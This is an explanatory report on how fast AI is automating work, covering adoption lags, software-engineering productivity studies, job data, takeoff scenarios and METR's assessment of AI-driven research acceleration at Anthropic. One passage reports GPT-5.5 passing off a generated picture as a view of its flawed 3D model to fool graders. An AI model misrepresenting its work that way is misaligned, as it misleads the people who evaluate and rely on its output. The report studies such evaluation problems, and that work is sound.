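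The estimate draws partly on the author's own trials. On each of two big software projects, AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work, given one or two hours of human guidance and an occasional reminder to keep going. The code was untidy and had bugs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an AI that worked on a single programming task for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

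When work is easy to check, an AI can correct its mistakes as it goes. It can write tests, run its program, see what fails and try again, so a mistake delays the job but doesn't ruin it. In the earlier example of a job with 100 steps, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of jobs. If it always notices a failed step and gets one more try at it, with the same chance of success, it finishes 99% of them.

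Easy checking also helps during training, because a company can automatically reward a model each time it succeeds. Redwood Research suggests that this matters less than a model's ability to check its own work during a task. When only the company can check the results, models do much worse than when they can check their own work, and not much better than on tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

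The same AI can do much better on checkable work than on other work. In another of Redwood Research's trials, AI tried to improve on AI research that people had already refined. It made the equivalent of a few days' to just over a week's progress, because it was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. The post also estimates that at 90% success, AI's time horizon is limited to hours or days, even for easily checked programming.

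Ease of checking helps explain why progress looks so uneven. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that are easy to check. But ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because the Remote Labor Index score also more than doubled between those two versions, and much of the work in that index is design and animation, which is harder to check.

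AI is still bad at judging such work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to agree with human judges on older models. The AI judge then put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human judges put it at 6.3%. Among other tricks, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and presented it as a view of its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface detail. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around inside it, which takes much the same skill as building a good 3D model.

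Hacking is on the easy side of this divide, and Redwood Research found AI "quite good" at doing it without human help. AI can therefore be much better at a dangerous task than at the average work task, and a government that waited for AI to master most office jobs before acting would be monitoring the wrong tasks.

### Whether the remaining tasks will fall together

The tasks that AI still fails may become possible at about the same time or years apart, depending on why it fails them. Suppose a job has ten such tasks left, and each requires good judgement and its own skill. If AI has all ten skills but lacks judgement, it will be able to do all the tasks once its judgement is good enough. If it has the judgement but learns only one skill a year, it will need ten years to become able to do them all. AI fails all ten tasks at the start in both cases, so the failure rate alone is not enough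 to predict which will happen.

There is some evidence that the same weakness holds models back on different tasks. Hong and colleagues found that models did worst at open-ended work and tasks that required judgement, and Redwood Research describes the same weakness in software and research. In the spread-of-difficulty model described earlier, tasks held up by one shared weakness are close together in difficulty. An AI's ability to check its own work could bring them even closer. For example, an AI that learned to operate design software well could both produce better designs and notice bad ones.

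But judgement may not be a single skill. Redwood Research thinks that good judgement in one field currently transfers poorly to others, and improves mostly through practice in that field or through the first, general stage of training. It guesses that progress from general training is two to three times slower than AI progress overall, though it expected unusually large gains in 2026. If judgement comes mainly from practice, AI will master tasks one field at a time, starting where practice is easiest to arrange. If it comes mainly from general training, one very large training run could improve judgement in many fields at once.

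So far, Epoch's own work has changed one task at a time. Its researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from their trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. People still do the other tasks. Hong and colleagues expect AI to meet the standard on more tasks as it improves, and expect people to hand over each task once AI meets the standard for it.

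Separate gaps in AI's abilities can still close at around the same time. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI forecast when AI would succeed at three of his tasks. He gave even odds of success by late 2027 for rebuilding the web interface described earlier, by mid-2028 for copying a finished article onto two websites, and by late 2028 or early 2029 for writing an article. AI was worst at the copying, which takes Ho about two hours of tedious clicking. All three dates fall within about a year and a half, even though the tasks need quite different skills.

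Ho did not expect to lose his job once AI could do all three tasks, because other tasks would then become bottlenecks. For example, if AI became better than his colleagues at preparing podcast questions, they would still need to ask good follow-up questions during the recording. People often notice such tasks only after AI has taken over the ones around them, so forecasters who start from a list of a job's known tasks will tend to predict full automation too early.

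## The gap between what AI could automate and what it does

The trials in the last section show what AI can do once someone sets up a task for it. Before it does that work in ordinary companies, they have to buy it, connect it to their systems and trust the results. Their use of AI can lag years behind its abilities, then catch up faster than those abilities ever grew.

### Two measures and their flaws

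*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory), which Anthropic published in March 2026, estimated this gap by comparing the tasks that language models could speed up in theory with the tasks for which people were using Claude at work. In computing and mathematics occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, and people were using Claude for 33%.

The theoretical figure comes from 2023 ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 judge every task in O\*NET, the database that the MIT trial also used. A task scored 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it took, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. The ratings were for a model that could take in only 2,000 words and had no information about recent events, so today's models can probably speed up some tasks that scored 0. But halving the time a task takes is much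 less than automating it. If AI halved the time for every task in an accounts department, each task would still need a person.

Massenkoff and McCrory based the observed figure on records of Claude's use from August and November 2025. A task counts as covered if it appeared often enough in work-related use. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) gives the minimum as 100 observations, about 0.0025% of the traffic. A covered task counts in full if people hand it over completely, and half if they work on it with Claude.

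This scoring creates part of the gap. If people used Claude for all of the 94% of tasks but always worked alongside it, the observed figure would be 47%. The measure also leaves out other companies' products, so a law firm that does all its research with a specialist legal tool adds nothing to the figure for legal work. In other ways the measure overstates AI's role. A task counts once it has a hundred uses, even if a million people still do it by hand, so the 33% figure for computing does not mean that AI does a third of the work. Some uses also fail, and Anthropic found in January 2026 that Claude succeeded less often at tasks that take people longer.

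The two figures are not independent either. Anthropic counts use only for tasks marked feasible in the 2023 ratings, so observed use can't exceed theoretical exposure. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that this kind of combined score can't serve as independent evidence of adoption.

Estimates of what AI could do also depend on how much weight a task gets if AI could speed it up only with extra software or the ability to interpret images. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the 2023 ratings with different weights for these tasks and counted the American workers in occupations that scored above 0.5.

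| Credit for tasks that need more than a language model alone | Workers in highly exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million |
| Half (the usual choice) | 36.2 million |
| Full | 74.1 million |

They argue that no data can settle which row is right. But how fast use could rise depends partly on how soon somebody could build the missing software, and AI that writes software should shorten that time.

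Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 Claude users in the spring what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than observed use in their occupations and lower than theoretical exposure. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The respondents were regular users, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, so their answers may overstate what AI could do for other workers.

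### A five-year lag

Suppose the share of all work that AI could do rises by two percentage points a year until it reaches 20%, then rises to 100% over the next three years. Suppose also that the share AI actually does is always the share it could have done five years earlier.

| Year | Work AI could do | Work AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 47% | 12% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 100% | 16% |
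| 5 | 100% | 20% |
| 6 | 100% | 47% |
| 7 | 100% | 73% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

When AI first becomes able to do everything, it does 16% of the work. Its use rises by two percentage points a year throughout the three years in which its ability changes most, so someone who tracked only use could reasonably conclude that nothing unusual was happening.

If every industry lags by the same amount, use still rises from 20% to 100% in three years, only later. Variation between industries would make the rise more gradual. If the quickest industries lagged by two years and the slowest by ten, the rise would last from year 2 to year 13.

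Nobody knows how long the lag will be. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. He also gives even odds that AI will go from being able to do 90% of those jobs to surpassing the greatest human experts in 90% of fields in under four years. So in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before companies have finished adopting the less capable AI that preceded it.

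### Why use falls behind

One of Anthropic's examples is authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies. This task received the top score in the 2023 ratings, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. To do this work, an AI would need access to patients' records and the pharmacy's software. Somebody would have to check its decisions, and the clinic would be responsible for a wrong dose.

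Even buying the software takes time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) describes companies gathering information, getting approval from their security and legal staff, and then running a small pilot. The time this takes varies so much between companies that Chen and Stratton could estimate the effects of AI by comparing early adopters with late ones.

Checking can take up much of the time that AI saves. Suppose a person takes ten hours to write a report. AI drafts it in one hour and the person needs four hours to check the draft, so the job takes five hours. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job still takes more than four. But if the drafts become so reliable that nobody needs to check them, the time falls from five hours to one, even if the AI gets no faster. A small gain in reliability could have that effect if it persuaded the employer to stop checking.

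Liability and regulation can keep people in the process even when AI makes fewer mistakes than they do. A company may want a named employee to approve its accounts, and a government may require a licensed doctor to sign a prescription. Alexander thinks regulation is the main reason the diffusion gap might last more than three years. But he notes that regulation delayed Waymo's self-driving taxis by only about five years, and that AI won't need government approval for every kind of job.

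Established habits add to the delay. Alexander estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, partly because people can try it on computers they already have.

### Software engineering as a test case

Software engineering has few legal barriers and AI is very good at much of the work, so the lag between capability and use should be short. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes coding agents going from promising tools in research papers to practical products in about a year. AI already writes most new code at some companies. Snap's chief executive put the share at his company at 65% in April 2026.

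AI tools have increased the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

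| Measure of output | Multiple of what it would have been without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links, since people still have to review the changes and prepare the releases. Earlier surveys found that developers spent 9% to 61% of their time writing code. If AI made coding instantaneous, the whole job would be 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast.

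New apps have become more common in most of the marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The study mostly covers public projects, so it could miss gains in software that companies write for themselves.

Chen and Stratton use internal data from about 700 companies, running to March 2026. After a company adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote about 30% more code. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the submitted code needed revision. The 30% increase is far below the one in the GitHub study, partly because it averages over everyone at a company, including engineers who hardly used the new tools. A company that has adopted AI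 can therefore still leave much of its potential unused.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, offer a more general explanation by dividing software engineering into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has taken over much of the building, but engineers still need to understand the system well enough to make the decisions and take responsibility for the result. They conclude that even instant, perfect coding would now change little.

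Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the evidence up to early 2026, but part of the bottleneck could disappear as AI improves. They say teams can't release untested code because today's AI is so unreliable. Demirer and colleagues expect future gains to depend partly on whether AI writes code that needs less review. If it does, releases could rise quickly without developers writing more code than they do now.

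### What has happened to jobs

Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, reports that the United States had more software developers per head in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly. Federal Reserve economists cited by Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three years, a slowdown of that size would leave nearly 9% fewer engineers than otherwise.

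Companies can reduce their staff by hiring fewer beginners instead of firing people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses American payroll records up to September 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work rather than assisting with it, which makes AI a more plausible cause. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) describes a similar split in software, where job listings rose 15% while young developers' employment fell 20%.

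Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. They could have detected a rise of about one percentage point, so they would have detected a white-collar recession that doubled these workers' unemployment rate from 3% to 6%. They did find that young people had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this result was barely statistically significant. Some of these young people may have stayed in their old jobs or returned to education.

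Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* found that the shares of workers across the economy in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Productivity figures are harder to interpret. In February 2026 officials cut their estimate of American job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Fortune (2026) reported that Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that AI was raising productivity, while another economist, Slok, saw no sign of AI in the statistics on employment, productivity or inflation.

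Most of these figures describe 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They also measure what AI does only indirectly, because an employer may keep its staff while AI takes over much of their work, or cut jobs before AI can do any of the work. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

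### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think software engineering shows what will happen elsewhere. They call AI a "normal technology", by which they mean it will change the world through the same slow process as earlier inventions. Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology* separates this process into new methods, products built on them, early adoption, and adaptation by people and organisations. Fast progress at the first stage doesn't necessarily speed up the others. *Lab vs. Life* quotes one of the pair's examples, GPT-4's reported score in the top tenth on the bar exam. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, but much of a lawyer's work requires other skills.

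In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". If every advance in AI has to pass through products, contracts and retraining, even a leap in ability should have gradual effects.

The main reply is that advanced AI could do much of the adapting. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Alexander argues that companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire technicians, security experts and people to write specialist software, and that a sufficiently capable AI could do all of those jobs. A company could sign a contract one day, and the next day the AI could begin connecting itself to the company's systems and planning how to train the staff.

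The strength of this reply depends on the cause of the delay. It is strongest for integration, which is largely programming. It is weaker for checking, because an AI that makes mistakes may miss the same mistakes when it reviews its work. AI can't repeal a law or take a professional's place in court, though it could help companies collect the safety evidence regulators ask for. Competition may weaken habits, as companies that adopt AI take customers from those that don't.

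Narayanan and Kapoor answer that societies can decide to keep people in charge through laws and shared norms, even once AI no longer needs human direction. But a country or company that chose otherwise might gain an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from software can't settle the question, because it comes from a period when AI still needed people to direct and check it. Williams, who sympathises with the sceptics, thinks their best arguments count against the predicted speed and scale of the change but not its direction (*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, 2026).

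### From capable AI to a changed physical world

Even if AI spread through every office, it might take much longer to change factories, power stations and weapons. Cotra (2026) argues in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that this delay is now the main source of disagreement. Ten years ago, people argued about whether AGI was decades away. Many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect AGI within a few years, but think it will take a very long time to transform the world.

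Cotra's measure is the speed of progress in physical technology. She imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years' worth of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, those fields would make in each calendar year.

In the fast scenario described earlier, AI improves itself first, and physical technology advances rapidly afterwards. In the slow scenario, AI has to automate robots and chip factories before its progress can speed up further progress. People would see physical signs of the change before AI could do all of science, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. They think AI might make research modestly faster or just keep it from slowing down.

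The pace of technological progress determines how much a lead in AI matters. If technology moves at one and a half times its old pace, a country's six-month lead equals nine months of progress at the old pace. At 20 times the old pace, the same lead equals ten years, and at 200 times it equals a century, which could be enough to defeat any rival.

Cotra's measure has an advantage over job figures, because a country could protect every office job by law while its laboratories made rapid progress. But it would give little warning in her fast scenario, where the physical changes come last. Using it would also require agreement on what counts as a year's progress in a field such as materials.

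Alexander uses a similar measure for an AI that could make a century of technological progress in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that such an AI will appear within two years of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 50% chance within ten. One reason he expects a longer wait is that inventors usually need experience with one generation of technology before they can design the next. If so, slow adoption would hold back research as well as sales.

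### How unused potential could be released quickly

The larger the gap between what AI could do and what it does, the more its use can jump without any improvement in AI. In the lag example, AI can do all of the work by year 3 but does only 16% of it. Suppose the lag then shrinks from five years in year 3 to three and a half in year 4 and two in year 5. Use rises to 33% in year 4 and 100% in year 5. The jump in year 5 is 67 percentage points, although ability never rose by more than 27 points in a year and stopped rising in year 3.

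Potential automation counts only tasks that organisations could adapt to AI within a year, so in principle they could close the whole gap between potential and actual automation in about a year. They could not all do so at once if they were competing for the same few specialists, but AI agents that could do the specialists' work would remove that limit.

AI use is most likely to jump suddenly where one obstacle holds back many tasks. For example, if hospitals can't use AI for a hundred tasks because no insurer will cover its mistakes, a single new insurance policy could make all hundred possible. If each task had its own obstacle, removing one would have a much smaller effect. A recession could also speed up adoption by putting many companies under pressure to cut costs at the same time.

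AI companies may also be leaving some of their models' potential unused. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that these companies concentrate on automating AI research and have little reason to develop unrelated skills first. On this view, public models would perform far below their potential at other work for a year or two, then improve quickly once the companies turn to it. Automation would then feel more abrupt to a teacher or novelist than to an AI researcher. This prediction assumes that companies will keep neglecting markets where they could already make money. It also partly contradicts Christiano's argument that companies look hard for every useful gain.

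Software developers adopted coding agents within about a year, and the volume of code rose enormously, but the gains shrank once the code reached human reviewers. For AI use to jump across a whole industry, AI would also have to overcome bottlenecks later in the process, such as human review, or people would have to stop requiring checks.

Most of these delays apply to lawful businesses. A criminal who uses AI to break into computers needs no approval from a legal department and does not have to answer for its mistakes, so people may put a model to harmful use much sooner than they put it to office work. The lag can also be very short at the companies that build AI, because their staff can use a new model in their own research before customers can buy it.

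## Measurements of acceleration inside Anthropic

If AI speeds up research, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build it, but outsiders rarely see those companies' internal data. Anthropic let METR examine its data in August 2026, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason.

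### What METR could see

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the estimate for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team did not have free access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. For the newest models, the team therefore relied largely on results that Anthropic gave them.

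METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

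Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could describe only the kinds of evidence that were missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for a future model, so readers can't check the main conclusion.

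Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR as implying that the non-public evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic had conflicting interests in how much acceleration it measured. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was about to sell shares to the public and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. Rapid progress might please investors and would support Amodei's argument. But Anthropic had promised extra safety measures if AI doubled its pace, which gave it a reason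 to prefer a lower figure.

### How the index measures progress

METR's main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built the original to combine many tests into one scale. It gives every model a capability C, and every test a difficulty D and a steepness a, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores to the curve

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

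A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 100, a hard one has a difficulty of 120, and both have a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 110 will score 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 130 will score 95% on the easy test and 73% on the hard one. The gain is 22 percentage points on the easy test and 46 on the hard one, but both correspond to the same 20-point gain on the index. Researchers can therefore compare models that never took the same tests, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

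The points on the index have no natural meaning, so the number a company gains per year is what matters. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) notes that a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. If the horizon had been doubling every six months, it would double every three months at twice the slope.

The index shares the problems of the tests it combines. METR warned that Anthropic's tests were increasingly saturated, meaning the models were getting nearly everything right. In the example, going from 130 to 140 raises the score on the easy test by only about three percentage points, so a few faulty questions could distort the estimate. dprkay suggests there may also be a bias towards straight lines, because people write harder tests in response to better models.

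### Twice the earlier rate

On this index, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement, which also drew on the hidden evidence, was "around twice", but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes that judgement to most of the staff who worked on the assessment, so it was apparently not unanimous.

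The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to public tests than other companies' models. If the first reason is right, Anthropic has accelerated less than 1.9 suggests, and if the second is right, 1.4 is the misleading figure.

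An estimate of acceleration for all developers may also be lower than one for Anthropic because part of the earlier period already included faster progress by OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that progress at the leading edge of AI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration then, but had a similar speedup in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup should not be the result of the same improvement in training, arriving a year later. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time.

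METR partly agrees. It thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its reasons for the 80% figure are redacted. Of the eleven researchers it quoted, two mentioned hiring as a factor, by dprkay's count, and one favoured an explanation that the report identifies only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

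The 80% is a share of the extra progress, not of all Anthropic's progress. At 1.9 times the old rate, the extra progress is 0.9 of the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI would then account for a 1.7-fold speedup, the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their forecasts. If AI accounted for only half of the extra progress, the speedup would be about 1.45-fold, and if nostalgebraist is right, it could be much smaller.

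The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks. METR was uncertain to what extent faster progress on such tasks carries over to broader abilities. This uncertainty is serious because models do much worse at work that is hard to check.

### One jump or a steeper slope

Claude Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models, appeared in the spring of 2026 and did much better than anything the company had released before. The index could therefore reflect one big jump, after which Anthropic continued at its old pace, whereas METR's estimate implies a lasting trend break.

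A single year of data can easily fit both a steeper slope and a one-time jump. METR's trend line for recent models rises about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading of the graph. That is 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, which implies that the earlier rate was about 15 points a year. The table compares the steeper slope with a made-up alternative in which the old slope continues, with a 14-point jump after six months.

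| Time since October 2025 | Points gained with one jump | Points gained with a steeper slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 7 |
| 6 months, just before the jump | 8 | 15 |
| 6 months, just after the jump | 22 | 15 |
| 12 months | 29 | 29 |
| 18 months | 37 | 44 |

The totals are identical after twelve months. To tell the two possibilities apart, METR needed models from between these dates, or models newer than any Anthropic had released. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could support a case for a jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress. But the internal models were too good to fit that explanation. Including the recent ones raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

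That rules out a jump with no acceleration after it, but a jump followed by a milder acceleration is still possible. When dprkay redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos existed, to give researchers time to make use of it, raised the ratio only to 1.69. Both figures are lower than METR's 1.9, though well within its interval. They rest on a handful of models with wide margins of error, and dprkay thought the whole pattern might be noise.

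It is odd that Mythos was so much larger and better without any acceleration in training compute. One explanation dprkay considers is that Mythos followed the existing compute trend, while Anthropic used less compute than the trend implied for the Opus models around it. Progress would then look more sudden in the public record than it was. Opus models have since improved even faster than Mythos models, at nearly 35 points a year by dprkay's estimate. This may be because they can learn from Mythos's answers, in which case their improvement should slow once they catch up.

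METR (2026) tested Mythos 5, a later member of the family, in June. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but the results were consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement". This was an early sign that Anthropic did not need a second Mythos-sized jump to keep up the faster pace. It is weak evidence, though, because the 38 tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do.

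The most likely explanation is probably that Mythos was above the old trend and that progress after it was also faster. A slope 1.6 times the old one, instead of 1.9, would still be a trend break, and Anthropic would gain an extra year's worth of progress about every 20 months.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model that doubles the pace of progress must be increasing research labour far more than twofold. She works backwards from the pace of progress to the amount of extra labour that could have produced it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence.

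| What speeds up | Main assumption | Speedup needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR's estimate is roughly right | 2 times |
| Discovery of better methods | Training compute grows no faster than before | 2 to 3 times |
| Researchers' labour, when the acceleration began | Labour and experiments matter equally | 4 to 9 times |
| Researchers' labour now | Discoveries get harder as they accumulate | About 10 times |

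Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must account for all of the acceleration. If each source used to provide half of the progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since half of three plus half of one is two. If methods used to provide two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three because she is unsure how large the acceleration is and how much of it is due to AI.

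To find better methods, a company needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, known as Cobb-Douglas, in which the two multiply each other:

pace of discovery = (labour)^0.5 × (experimental compute)^0.5

The exponents of one half mean that labour and compute matter equally. With the same compute, AI therefore has to multiply researchers' labour by four to double the pace and by nine to triple it.

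This step depends heavily on the exponents, which nobody has measured well. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 and compute 0.3, the labour uplift needed would be between 2.7 and 4.8 times. With the exponents reversed, it would be between 10 and 39 times. The formula also assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were one half, and they were otherwise equally important, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of discovery. A threefold gain would then require something besides labour, such as more chips for experiments.

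Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that discovers things three times as fast also uses up the easy discoveries three times as fast. If, ignoring chips, keeping up the old pace took 50% more labour each year, then sustaining three times that pace would require labour to grow about 3.4-fold a year (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). If hiring still increases labour by only 50% a year, AI's contribution has to grow 2.25-fold a year, or 1.5-fold in six months. An initial uplift of sixfold or sevenfold would therefore have to reach about tenfold after six months just to keep progress at three times the old pace.

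Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. She defines a tenfold uplift as researchers getting as much done as if they thought, read and typed ten times faster. This is a bigger speedup than giving each researcher a team of ten, because a team of ten rarely does ten times the work of one person. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

Cotra's result is close to the uplift of about 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report from internal models. But people are bad at this kind of estimate. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined an earlier internal figure of 4x and judged it very unlikely that the models really sped up all of the employees' work that much. The staff's estimate therefore adds only a little support to Cotra's.

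Another estimate is based on the amount of code merged. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that, under every standard economic model he tried, this increase meant coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. For example, if output is the product of code and all other inputs, weighted equally, eight times as much code multiplies output by about 2.8, the square root of eight.

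Kwa assumed that a line of code was still worth as much as it had been before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. In the example, if the new code took twice as many lines to do the same work, the uplift would drop to two. Demirer and colleagues found that AI increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

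By the formula for a partly automated job, a tenfold uplift means that people can be spending at most a tenth of the old working time on whatever AI can't speed up. Meetings, reading and deciding what to try next would have to fit into that tenth, unless AI has sped them up as well. This seems doubtful for models that METR found unable to make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. The researchers it interviewed described only "signs of life" there. But if people's share has fallen that far, halving it again could nearly double the uplift, and the next acceleration would come quickly. Cotra concludes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further in that time.

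### The disputed twofold threshold

Anthropic has published a policy threshold that depends directly on these measurements. It appears in the July 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. As Cotra explains it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress under the policy when two conditions hold. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

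In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that this argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. Evidence that a model can't do all of the research doesn't rule out that it is making the research much faster, which could contribute to the same danger.

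METR also criticised a survey in which Anthropic's staff judged what the model could do. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

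By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research to one that required it to judge how fast research was moving. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this change. It also says that one limitation of its safety case is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic's public finding that Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company added to its products, and that research was significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast.

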